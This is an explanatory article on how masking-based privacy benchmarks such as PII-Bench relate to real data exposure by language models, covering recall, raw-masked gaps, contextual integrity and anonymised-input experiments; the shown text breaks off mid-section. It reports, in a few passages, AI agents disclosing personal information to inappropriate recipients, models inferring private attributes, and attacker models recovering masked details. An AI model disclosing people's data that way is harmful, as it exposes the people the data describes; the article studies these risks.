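# Measuring privacy preservation in language models: what masking-based benchmarks can and cannot show about real data exposure

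## What masking-based benchmarks measure and what is inferred from them

A masking-based benchmark tests privacy protection for text. Software removes or replaces the personally identifiable information (PII) in a fixed set of texts. Researchers then measure either how completely the PII is gone or how well a language model does its task on the altered texts compared with the originals. PII is information that identifies a person, alone or combined with other information. Language models process a great deal of it in support tickets, medical notes, emails and chatbot questions.

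Readers usually infer more from the resulting score than it measures. A company that reads "98% of identifiers removed" wants to know what will happen to its customers' names and phone numbers once a model is running, and no benchmark of this kind observes that directly. The score predicts it only if several assumptions hold, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

### One message in three forms

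Suppose a customer writes to the support desk of a payment company. The message is invented, but ordinary.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw | Hi, Marta Keller here, 555-0142. I'm the vet in Alder Creek and my card reader has been dead since Monday. Can someone call me? |
| With placeholders | Hi, [PERSON] here, [PHONE]. I'm the [JOB] in [TOWN] and my card reader has been dead since Monday. Can someone call me? |
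| With surrogates | Hi, Joan Whitlock here, 555-0178. I'm the florist in Marsh End and my card reader has been dead since Monday. Can someone call me? |

Masking turns a raw message into a sanitised one by removing or replacing identifiers before anyone uses the text. The replacement can be a placeholder, which is a label, or a surrogate, which is a realistic but false value.

Keller's name and phone number are direct identifiers, since each singles her out by itself. Her job and her town are quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only in combination with other details. Gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63 and 87% of the US population, according to research cited in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022). The distinction between the two types also depends on the setting. In a large city, "vet" narrows the search very little,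 but if Alder Creek has only one vet, Keller's job and town together identify her almost as well as her name does. Re-identification means working out whom a text is about after masking.

This is why Pilán and colleagues separate de-identification from anonymisation. De-identification removes identifiers of predefined types, such as the 18 that US health privacy rules list. Anonymisation, under European data protection law, requires irreversibly removing anything that could identify the person, directly or indirectly. A tool that deleted only Keller's name and number would have de-identified her message without anonymising it.

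The choice between placeholders and surrogates also matters, and a fair comparison has to hold everything else constant. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) does this by preparing each document in raw, surrogate and placeholder form and replacing the same text in both masked forms. Its surrogates come from a keyed hash of the name, so the same name always receives the same false name. The method ignores titles and capitalization, but it treats a surname alone as a different name from the full name. Keller could therefore appear as two people across her correspondence, and two unrelated Kellers could appear as the same person.

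Surrogates generally leave text more usable than placeholders do. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that over 1,123 queries, surrogates retained 94.85% of semantic utility (an automatic measure of similarity in meaning) and placeholders 81.59%. In a simulated attack on 100 queries, a language model recovered none of the original values from the surrogate messages and 1.53% from the placeholder messages. This attack tests only the recovery of replaced values, which is narrower than re-identification. An attacker who cannot recover the name "Marta Keller" may still identify her from a job and a town that the tool left in place.

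### Three quantities called privacy preservation

Tests of masking tools mostly score how well the tools remove identifiers. The basic measure is recall, the share of identifiers in a text that the tool finds. If a tool masks Keller's name, number and town but leaves her job, its recall on the message is 3/4. Precision is the share of masked items that needed masking, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

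A masking tool can have high recall and still reveal who a document is about. If a name occurs four times and the tool masks three occurrences, recall over mentions is 75%, but readers can still see the name. Pilán and colleagues therefore count an identifier as protected only when every mention of it is masked, and they score direct identifiers separately. On their test set of European court cases, Microsoft's open-source masking tool Presidio reached a recall of 0.707 over all identifiers but only 0.460 on direct ones. It missed the court case numbers, each of which is enough to identify the applicant.

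Misses can also be counted by document. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) uses document-level leakage, the share of documents in which the tool missed at least one identifier, as its main safety measure. If a tool finds each identifier with probability *r*, independently of the others, a document with *n* identifiers contains at least one miss with probability 1 − *r*ⁿ. At *r* = 0.98 and *n* = 24, this is about 38%. Real systems can do much worse. *LeakageBench* (2026) tested systems on 500 page images with about 24 marked identifiers each, and even the strongest configuration leaked critical identifiers on 96.8% of the pages that contained any. These systems had to read the text from an image first, so the figure does not carry over to plain text.

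The terminology adds to the confusion. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) reports a "privacy leakage" score of about 1% for its preferred model. This score is the share of identifying tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model failed to mask. It does not measure the share of documents with a missed token or the number of times someone's data reached the wrong person.

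Another kind of benchmark scores the language model that works on masked text, rather than the masking tool. The raw-masked gap is the model's task score on raw items minus its score on the same items after masking. *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) reports both scores for several models of that year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.8% at judging the sentiment of raw film reviews and 95.5% on masked ones. On school arithmetic problems, its score fell from 96.9% to 44.6%, a gap of 52.3 points. The score recovered to 90.1% when only names, places and organisations were masked, leaving the kinds of detail that the arithmetic depended on.

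The gap between masked and unmasked scores mostly reflects how much a task depends on the missing details. It can be negative. In a test of ambiguous pronouns, GPT-4o scored 85.2% on masked items and 80.0% on unmasked ones. Pal and colleagues also found that the smaller model Mistral 7B assigned made-up values to the name placeholders and reasoned from them to the correct answer. A small gap suggests that masked text is still usable for the task, but it does not measure whether a model would disclose private information.

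Keller's message shows how far these numbers can diverge. A tool may mask all four identifiers, for a recall of 1.0, and leave a support assistant unable to call her back because her phone number is gone. With the raw message, the assistant can call her, but neither recall nor the raw-masked gap measures whether it would also give her number to the next customer who asked for it.

The missing quantity is disclosure, which occurs when a model's output or action passes personal information to someone who should not receive it. Tests of disclosure leave the identifiers visible to the model and measure what it does with them. PrivacyLens, for example, has 493 scenarios for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it counts a violation when the agent's final action shares information that is inappropriate for that recipient in that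 context. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) discusses PrivacyLens alongside PII-Bench, which tests masking that takes the user's query into account, and criticizes all such tests for treating a disclosure as either appropriate or not. A yes-or-no score cannot measure how much less an assistant reveals by mentioning "a customer in Alder Creek" than by giving Keller's name.

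Deciding who should not receive a piece of information requires a standard, and most of this research takes one from contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory in an article on public surveillance, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It describes a flow by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information passes. If Keller gives a support desk her number so that it can call her back, the flow is appropriate. If the desk sells the number to an advertiser, the flow breaks the norm, even though the subject and the type of information are the same. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) therefore argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that privacy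 protection cannot rest on types of data alone. Masking tools rely largely on those types, and disclosure tests can also fall short of the theory. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) examined nine language-model studies that invoke it and found that eight, including the PrivacyLens study, had replaced its definition of privacy with something else, such as leakage of sensitive data or compliance with regulations.

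### From a score to a claim about deployment

Researchers and vendors make broad claims for tools that protect prompts. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, read 31 papers on the subject and found that over three quarters proposed a method for all uses of language models, and more than half did not discuss limitations or failure cases. All 11 publicly available tools they examined offered protection for general chatbot use rather than for a particular setting. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that sanitisation in particular gives users a misplaced sense of safety.

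Psychologists often test for things they cannot observe directly, and two of their terms are useful here. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this idea to AI by separating benchmark results from the capabilities people infer from them, since users care whether a system can do mathematics, and its score on any one mathematics test matters only as evidence of that. Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores forecast the outcome of interest, in this case exposure of personal data in deployment. Establishing it would require scoring several systems on a benchmark, following them in use, and checking whether the better scorers exposed fewer people's data.

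Language-model benchmarks often provide weak evidence about the concepts they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 of these benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, with many possible meanings or no clear one. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, so its percentages are not estimates for privacy tests.

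However, people seem to disagree about what is private even at the level of single words. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) reports how far annotators of the European court cases agreed on which passages were direct identifiers, quasi-identifiers or safe to leave. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.46 when compared passage by passage and 0.79 character by character. Recall measured against such annotations therefore depends partly on one annotator's judgement.

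*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats a benchmark score as support for an inference about a stated property. Inferring from a good masking score that a model is safe to deploy requires five assumptions.

1. Detection: the tool finds identifiers as completely in deployment as in the test. People do not type like benchmark authors, and Keller might well have written "marta keller 5550142 vet alder creek reader dead". Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared three detectors on tidy sentences and on messy ones with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Recall on locations fell from 0.725 to 0.457 for Presidio and for the language-processing library spaCy, which Presidio uses underneath, and from 0.938 to 0.471 for a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. Presidio still found every social security number, since these follow a fixed pattern. The size of the fall is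 uncertain. Both sets came from templates filled with generated values, including improbable town names such as "Salaston", and the tidy set held only 350 identifiers of nine types. With some 39 of a type, a recall of 0.725 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

2. Residue: the text left after masking does not identify anyone. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, object that sanitisation presupposes private information that one can specify formally and recognise easily. In their example Alice tells Bob a secret in a chat; delete every message Alice wrote, and Bob's reply still contains it. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, gave masked documents to a language model and counted the personal facts that it could still infer about each person in them.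 Even with more than 90% of the marked passages masked, the share of facts protected fell as low as 33%. That is a worst case, and the facts include such things as age and nationality, so an inferred fact is not yet a name.

3. Behaviour: scores on masked and raw items show how a model treats identifiers it can see. On a masked item the model has no name to disclose. On a raw item the scorer normally checks the answer to the task and nothing else. The two kinds of test also guard against different parties. In the set-up that Ganesh and colleagues describe, masking keeps identifiers from the model and its provider, whereas in a disclosure test the model already has them and the danger lies in whom it tells. The behaviour assumption is arguably the weakest of the five, because it asks a test of usefulness to stand in for a test of conduct.

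4. Representativeness: test texts resemble deployment texts in language, subject, format and the kinds of identifier they contain. This is hard to check, because real personal data is exactly what researchers cannot freely publish. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark of 13,427 records in 25 languages, includes the means to compare how detectors rank on synthetic and on real data, but reports no validated correlation between the two. The public collections of real text are too narrow for that, and a correlation on the small overlap would hold only for the overlap.

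5. Route: the input text is the route by which data are exposed. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five kinds of incident. A model may reproduce personal data from its training; a provider may lose or misuse chat logs; an agent may pass on what it has read; a model may infer private attributes from innocuous material; or it may assemble scattered public facts about a person. Masking a prompt keeps the masked details out of the provider's logs and away from an agent that reads the prompt. It does nothing about what a model learned in training or can look up. In one case that Mireshghallah and Li document, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions, in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Keller's number may likewise stand on her clinic's website, where a model with a search tool can find it however thoroughly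 the support desk masks its tickets.

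## PII-Bench: the same prompts with no, full and selective masking

Masking a prompt makes it safer to send but may make the answer worse. If a job-seeker asks a chatbot whether she could get a senior research post, and software has masked her degree and work history, the chatbot has very little information to base an answer on. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes selective masking as a compromise, which keeps the PII that the question depends on and masks the rest. Marta Keller wants someone to call her, so selective masking would leave her phone number in the message and replace her name, job and town.

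PII-Bench mainly tests whether models can tell which details to keep. In a smaller experiment, it also compares the same prompts unmasked, fully masked and selectively masked, scoring each version separately for privacy and usefulness.

### How the items are made

Each of the 2,842 items has a description of one or more fictional people, a question, a list of all the PII in the description and a shorter list of the PII needed to answer the question. Software first draws between 4 and 16 details for each person from 55 subcategories, which fall into seven types: names, codes such as phone and passport numbers, places, organisations, demographic details, dates, and quantities such as income. Fixed rules generate details such as phone numbers, while a language model generates addresses, employers and other details that have to sound plausible. GPT-4 then checks the details for contradictions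 and corrects them. For example, it changes a 22-year-old's 15 years' experience as a senior engineer to two years as a junior engineer. The details then become a CV, an employee record or a casual self-introduction. In descriptions of two people, the details must also fit the relationship, so colleagues share an employer and a parent is at least 18 years older than the child.

The software writes the question last, after the answer key. It picks one to three details from the description, invents a situation in which all of them matter, and refers to them in the question in general terms. In an example that Shen and colleagues show to some of the models under test, Sarah, a junior developer at Microsoft who lives in Seattle, asks which skills would help her advance from an "entry-level programming role" at a "leading software company". The answer key lists "Microsoft" and "junior developer".

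Questions like Sarah's make the relevant PII easy to spot. Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026), who present *CAPID*, a rival dataset, object that such explicit references make it trivial to link the needed PII to the question, whereas real users often ask in broader terms. They also describe PII-Bench as restricted to jobs, but a later version includes medical, legal, financial and housing questions. Explicit wording may also make full masking look less harmful than it would with vaguer questions, because a question that mentions a leading software company gives the answering model most of what it needs even after "Microsoft" is masked.

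Five annotators and the researchers checked the generated items. The annotators agreed 91.5% of the time on which PII a question needs, with a kappa of 0.873, which corrects for chance agreement. That is high for judgements about privacy, but the annotators were choosing from a list of options for questions that GPT-4 had written around the answer. The total of 2,842 items somewhat overstates the variety. It comprises 1,214 items about one person, 1,228 about two, 200 "hard" items that Shen and colleagues took from these same sets, and 200 that they made by combining five existing descriptions each.

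### Finding PII, judging it and masking the rest

The benchmark splits selective masking into three tasks. In the first, a model must find every piece of PII in the description and assign it to the right person and type. In the second, it must identify the PII that the question needs. The third combines the first two, and the model must mask the PII that the question doesn't need.

Models were much better at finding PII than at judging which PII was needed. On descriptions of one person, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.893 for detection under the strictest scoring. Its F1 for picking out the needed PII was 0.627 with a plain prompt and 0.716 with the best of the more elaborate prompts, compared with 0.951 for graduate students who had trained for the task. GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.842 when Shen and colleagues gave it a list of candidates to choose from, so part of the difficulty was finding the right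 words in the text rather than judging relevance. On the combined masking task, GPT-4o scored between 0.72 and 0.77.

These models date from 2024, and current ones would presumably do better. The more lasting problem is that using GPT-4o to decide which details to hide from OpenAI means sending OpenAI all of them first. The judge therefore has to run on the user's own device or another machine they trust. That usually means a small model, and small models did badly. Qwen2.5-3B scored between 0.17 and 0.38 at picking out the needed PII without a list to choose from.

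Training helps a model judge which details a question needs. Ponomarenko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their own data, and it judged relevance correctly for 93% of the details it had found in their synthetic test items. On 150 Reddit excerpts, accuracy fell to 80%. For details the question did not need, accuracy on Reddit was only 68%, so the model would have sent roughly a third of them to the provider.

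### The scores for privacy and usefulness

For the masking comparison, Shen and colleagues took 200 descriptions, prepared each prompt with no, full and selective masking, and had GPT-4o answer every version. They define the scores as follows.

- Privacy: *P* = 1 − Σ*C*(*e*, masked text) / Σ*C*(*e*, original text), where *C* counts how often the identifier *e* occurs and the sums run over all the PII in the original.
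- Usefulness: *U* combines two comparisons between the answer to the masked prompt and the answer to the unmasked one. The first is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The second is a rating from 1 to 10 by another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- Balance: *B* = *aP* + (1 − *a*)*U*, where *a* is the weight on privacy, between 0 and 1.

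Shen and colleagues set *a* at 0.5, and selective masking comes out best. The table adds the results for two other weights.

| Masking | *P* | *U* | *B* at *a* = 0.1 | *B* at *a* = 0.5 | *B* at *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Full | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Selective | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Which option scores best depends on *a*, the weight given to privacy. Full masking has a balance of *a* + 0.52(1 − *a*), or 0.52 + 0.48*a*. Selective masking has 0.83*a* + 0.89(1 − *a*), or 0.89 − 0.06*a*. The two are equal when 0.54*a* = 0.37, so full masking scores higher once *a* exceeds about 0.69. Sending the raw prompt scores best when *a* is below about 0.12. A clinic that would rather get a vague answer than send out a patient's details may well set *a* above 0.69, in which case full masking is its best option.

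The threshold of 0.69 is uncertain because Shen and colleagues do not state how they combine the two parts of *U*, and the result is sensitive to this choice. If full masking had scored 0.62 for usefulness instead of 0.52, the threshold would fall to about 0.61. Their instructions to the judge also state which form of masking produced each answer, which may bias the judgement towards the form expected to do better. Ponomarenko and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling the answers only A and B. On the Reddit excerpts, their two judge models preferred the answer after selective masking to the answer after full masking in 80% and 79% of cases. Selective masking therefore probably does produce more useful answers than full masking, although the size of the advantage in PII-Bench is uncertain.

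The privacy score has a different weakness, because the benchmark's design largely determines it in advance. An average item contains 13.30 pieces of PII, and the answer key marks 2.28 of them as needed. Perfect selective masking would leave those 2.28 in place and score about 1 − 2.28/13.30, or 0.83, which matches the published figure. The score of 1.00 for full masking is also unlikely to come from a working detector, since even the best models in the detection task missed or misplaced some PII. The masking in this comparison was most likely done from the answer key, or close to it. A real tool would leave some unneeded PII in place and remove some that was needed to answer the question, so it would score lower on both privacy and utility.

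### What P and U leave out

Like recall, *P* measures the masking and not the model that answers, so one could calculate it without running a language model. If Keller's phone number stays in the prompt because the question needs it, the number counts as exposed under *P*, whatever the assistant does with it.

*P* also counts every identifier equally, so it is 3/4 whether Keller's one unmasked detail is her phone number or her job. But a stranger can call her with the phone number, while "vet" without a town fits thousands of people.

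One of the real biographies that Shen and colleagues used to check their results shows that a person can remain identifiable despite a high score. It contains 16 pieces of PII, including the subject's name, degrees and former employers. The question is about running a young company, and the key marks only "CEO" and "Moonshot AI" as needed. Correct selective masking would remove the other 14, including the name, for a *P* of about 0.88, but anyone could still find the name by looking up who runs Moonshot AI.

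This pattern is probably common, because questions rarely depend on direct identifiers. In CAPID, the annotators marked names as relevant in 1% of cases and codes in none, but occupations in 52% and health details in 56%. Selective masking therefore tends to remove names and leave quasi-identifiers. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) try to measure the risk from quasi-identifiers with *k*-anonymity, the number of people who fit all the details left in a text. A language model estimates the share of the population with each trait, and multiplying the shares by the population gives *k*. When they tuned one local model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite queries, the PII it leaked rose from 35% to 67%, but its anonymity score fell only from 94 to 89 out of 100. The anonymity score could be at fault for this discrepancy. Li and colleagues caution that their estimates are not calibrated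 against real population statistics, and that the estimator may use the whole population when it has too little information.

*U* measures how similar an answer is to the answer to the raw prompt. The unmasked prompt scores 1.00 because its answer is compared with itself. If the raw answer mentions the user's illness unnecessarily, an answer that leaves it out scores lower. Full masking lowers the score by 0.48, which is a kind of raw-masked gap for free-text answers.

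Part of that loss may come from leaving placeholders in the answer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, restore the original details before judging the answer. If a chatbot drafts a letter to "[NAME1]", software on the user's side can fill in the name without the provider seeing it. Shen and colleagues describe no such step, so their figure for full masking may understate the performance users would get from a well-designed tool.

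Zhou and colleagues also drop the privacy weight and instead look for the most private prompt whose answer reaches a minimum level of usefulness. On the PII-Bench scores, a minimum of 0.8 selects selective masking and a minimum of 0.5 selects full masking. Someone still has to choose the minimum, but it is arguably easier to interpret than a weight between two scores with unrelated scales.

Their results also suggest that the PII a question needs depends on which model answers it. They searched for the most private acceptable version of each of 315 real messages to chatbots, choosing whether to delete each detail, replace it with something more general or keep it. With GPT-5 answering, they could delete 85.7% of the details and had to keep only 5.7%. With the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B, they had to keep 69.7%. A stronger model evidently needs less information, so an answer key that suits one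 model may expose too much to another. The search would not protect anyone in practice, since it sends the raw prompt to the model for comparison. When asked to predict the right choices without a search, models mostly kept too much.

### What removal before sending achieves

A good reply to much of this criticism is that once a user has removed an identifier from a prompt, the provider cannot store it, train on it, lose it in a breach or repeat it to someone else. Li and colleagues name reuse in training and server breaches as the main dangers of sharing information with chatbots, and removing identifiers before sending a prompt protects against both without requiring trust in the provider. For this purpose, how the answering model behaves does not matter, and *P* usefully measures how much of the marked PII stays on the user's side.

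The protection can be substantial even on real queries. In *PAPILLON* (2024), a trusted local model rewrites the user's query, sends the rewritten version to a stronger remote model and adapts the reply. Li and colleagues report that it maintained answer quality on 85.5% of queries while leaking 7.5% of the private information. Removed details are also hard to guess from the surrounding text. When Zhou and colleagues asked two other models to recover them, the models succeeded between 2.7% and 7.7% of the time, depending on the dataset.

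But the guarantee covers only what was removed. Selective masking deliberately sends the remaining details, about one in six in PII-Bench, and those details accumulate. If Keller asks one question that needs her town and another the next day that needs her job, a provider that stores both under the same account has the combination that identifies her. PII-Bench evaluates each prompt separately, so both could score highly.

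### The check against real biographies

To test whether results on fictional people hold for real ones, Shen and colleagues built a small second dataset, PII-Real, with 100 items. They took 20 prominent AI researchers from a published ranking, collected their professional profiles from public web pages, marked the PII by hand and had experts write the questions. They then compared the models' results on PII-Real with those on the one-person synthetic items.

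The models ranked in nearly the same order. Shen and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) of 0.988 for finding PII and 0.998 for each of the other two tasks. They conclude that PII-Bench reliably predicts the relative performance of models in authentic privacy scenarios.

However, the published scores do not give 0.988 if each model counts once. The detection test covered seven models. Under the strictest scoring, their order is the same on both datasets, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B swap fourth and fifth place. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Σ*d*² is 2 and *n* is 7, so ρ = 1 − 12/336, or about 0.96. With seven models and no ties, ρ cannot fall between this value and 1.

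Pooling the seven models' scores on three metrics as 21 separate points does reproduce the figure of 0.988. Pooling five models under six prompts, for 30 points, reproduces 0.998. Pooling makes the sample look larger without adding any models, and the points are far from independent because a model that does well on one metric usually does well on the others.

A correlation of 0.96 is still high, but it is based on only seven models. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right* (Perlitz et al., 2025) analysed more than 40 benchmarks and found that overlooked choices of method can significantly change this kind of result. It recommends using at least ten models, as *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes, because with fewer the correlation depends heavily on which models are included. Two of the seven are small models that score well below the other five, and almost any language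 test would rank them last.

Largely unrelated tests also often rank models similarly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Strong models tend to do well at most things, so similar rankings are weak evidence that two tests measure the same ability, and even weaker evidence that either one measures privacy.

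The scores are more informative than the ranking. On strict detection, every model scored slightly higher on the real biographies, by 0.01 to 0.03. This suggests that the synthetic descriptions of one person are about as difficult as real professional biographies, which is useful to know because a benchmark of invented people could easily have been much easier than real text.

Professional biographies are a narrow sample of real text, though. People write them for publication, in full sentences with correct capitalization. The example that Shen and colleagues print has no places, codes or quantities marked, although those three types make up 42% of the PII in the synthetic one-person items. The 100 items come from 20 profiles, so each biography is used about five times.

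The subjects' fame may make their names easier for models to detect as well. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on some 12,000 real but uncommon names, each one letter away from the name of something else, such as a place or mineral. Most models found nearly all of a set of popular American first names, but their recall on the uncommon names was typically 20 to 40 points lower. The names and sentences were chosen to be difficult, so the drop is not an estimate for ordinary users. But it suggests that 20 leading researchers, whose names appear all over the web, are an easy test.

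Shen and colleagues report results on PII-Real for the three tasks, but no values of *P* or *U*, so the masking comparison's figures of 0.83 and 0.89 come entirely from synthetic prompts. Real prompts were available. Zhou and colleagues drew their 315 messages from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations, and Li and colleagues found 166 suitable queries among 40,000 opening messages. Running the comparison on such logs would show how well selective masking works on what people actually type, but not whether the details left in the prompts ever reached anyone else, which depends on what providers did with them afterwards.

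## Task accuracy with real names and with anonymised ones

PII-Bench has to measure how similar two free-text answers are. When a task has a right answer, researchers can measure the effect of masking directly by comparing a model's accuracy on the original inputs with its accuracy on anonymised versions.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, set out this protocol for software logs, the records of events that computer systems keep. An analyst trains a model *g* on original logs, for example to spot faults, and then tests it on original and on anonymised logs:

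Δ = *M*(*g*, original test logs) − *M*(*g*, anonymised test logs)

*M* is a score such as accuracy or F1. The analyst trains the model only once, so a difference between the scores must come from the inputs or from chance. With a chatbot, *g* is the already trained model.

Zhang and colleagues also mention a variant in which the analyst retrains the model on anonymised logs. Comparing results with and without retraining would help to explain a gap in accuracy between real and anonymised names. A model that has seen only real network addresses may fail on placeholders because they are unfamiliar. Retraining could fix that, but it could not restore information that the placeholders no longer carry.

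The survey scores privacy separately, by counting the sensitive items that a detector still finds after anonymisation. This count leaves out any item the detector misses. If the same program masks the logs and checks them, it will tend to miss the same items both times and report almost no exposure.

The gap is also a net figure. If a model answers 90 of 100 raw items correctly and 88 of the masked versions, masking may have made two correct answers wrong, or it may have made twelve wrong and corrected ten others.

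### Access rules with meaningful names and with codes

Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation, Not Selection*, used language models to work out an organisation's access rules from a log of past decisions. Each log entry records a request's attributes, such as the person's role and the type of resource, and whether the system granted the request. A rule combines attribute values, such as "contractor" and "sandbox" (an isolated test environment), and grants every request that has all of them. The aim is to find the shortest list of rules that covers every granted request and no refused one, so that a person can check it.

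The language model only proposes rules. Ordinary software discards any proposal that would have granted a refused request and picks a small set from the rest. The model then receives feedback on which of its proposals failed and why, and proposes rules once more.

Kumar and colleagues wrote nine rules for each of two invented organisations, one in general IT and one in finance, and generated logs of 2,000 granted and 600 refused requests. Recall here means the share of the nine true rules that the model found. A true rule counts as found if a proposed rule covers at least 90% of the granted requests that the true rule covers. They then replaced the attribute names and values with codes such as A1 and v001 and repeated the test on the same logs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

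| Recall | IT, real names | IT, codes | Finance, real names | Finance, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| Conventional method | 0.778 | 0.778 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The conventional method looks for values shared by groups of granted requests. It never uses the names, so renaming cannot change its results, which makes it a good control. On the IT log, the language model lost six of the nine rules when codes replaced the names, and it fell behind the conventional method. An organisation with a coded log would therefore do better with the conventional method.

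Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference between the two logs to the number of examples. The rarest rule covered only 6 to 12 granted requests in the IT logs, compared with 19 to 23 in the finance logs. A model that can read "contractor" and "sandbox" can guess a rule from very few examples, but with plenty of examples it can find the pattern even in codes. Feedback on failed proposals also helped the model more when it had the names, raising its recall on the IT log by 0.333, compared with 0.111 without them.

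This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited because the comparison with codes used one log per organisation and one run per condition. With real names, Kumar and colleagues tested five logs per organisation, and recall ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 for IT and from 0.56 to 1.00 for finance. The fall to 0.333 is well below the IT range. The finance result is much less certain because the model found between five and nine rules on those logs with nothing masked, so a single pair of runs could easily fail to show a loss of one or two rules. The organisations also differ in their vocabulary and rules, not just in the number of examples. A better test would anonymise several logs from one organisation while varying how rare its rarest rule is.

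Words such as "contractor" don't identify anyone by themselves, so the experiment is better evidence about the value of meaningful words than about personal data. Kumar and colleagues present the result as a measured drawback of anonymisation and leave open whether the privacy benefit would outweigh it.

### Two tests on prompts

Masking reduces performance much less when a model only has to copy a name from the prompt into the answer. In 2025, researchers tested this with personal introductions, cover letters and business emails. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each generated 150 prompts containing realistic names, places and employers, and the same two models wrote the answers. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 10.

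| Version of the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 9.95 | 9.76 |
| Placeholders, left in the answer | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| Placeholders, originals restored in the answer | 9.37 | 8.41 |
| Surrogates, originals restored in the answer | 8.57 | 7.43 |

Most of the apparent loss came from rating letters that still contained placeholders. After software restored the original details, the gap was 0.58 points for GPT-4o and 1.35 for Llama. Surrogates did worse than placeholders, whereas *SurrogateShield* reports the reverse. This is possibly because, when Microsoft is the surrogate for Google, the cover letter may praise Microsoft's products, which makes no sense after the software changes the name back.

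Adding a short description to each placeholder, such as "a large software company", raised GPT-4o's rating to as much as 9.70. But the descriptions also helped an attacking model guess the hidden details, and it recovered 54% of them instead of 17%. Both percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary users, because the prompts tended to name famous organisations.

In *Prϵϵmpt* (2026), Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues replace each sensitive value according to how the model uses it. They assume that only the format matters for names, phone numbers and card numbers, so their software encrypts each of these into another value of the same format. A 16-digit card number becomes a different 16-digit number, and a key on the user's side reverses the change in the answer. Ages and salaries matter for their size, so the software adds random noise that tends to keep the result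 close to the original. For example, a monthly salary of $12,000 might become $11,500.

The noise guarantees that, for any two true values *x* and *x*′, the probability of a given output differs by at most a factor of e^(ε|*x* − *x*′|). A small ε makes even quite different salaries hard to tell apart, while a large one protects only values that are close together. The guarantee covers only the values that the detector finds, not what the rest of the prompt reveals.

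Models are almost as accurate with anonymised values as with real ones when only the format of the values matters. GPT-4o's German translations of English sentences containing names scored 0.287 for the raw text and 0.278 for the encrypted text on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. When GPT-4 looked up facts in a supplied document, it answered all 31 questions correctly with encrypted values of the right format. It answered 24 correctly when the replacements had the wrong format, such as an eight-digit postal code, and 22 when they were long random strings.

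When the size of a value matters to the task, the accuracy gap depends on how much noise is added. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to calculate with figures from company accounts. The median error was zero with the raw figures, 2.4% at ε = 2 and 40% at ε = 0.1. The same tool can therefore have a small gap or a large one, and the easiest way to shrink the gap is to protect the data less.

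### What else can cause a gap

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested the swap on a larger scale in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, using five older models and 6,210 items from eleven benchmarks. Their software replaced names, places and amounts with numbered placeholders and restored the originals before scoring.

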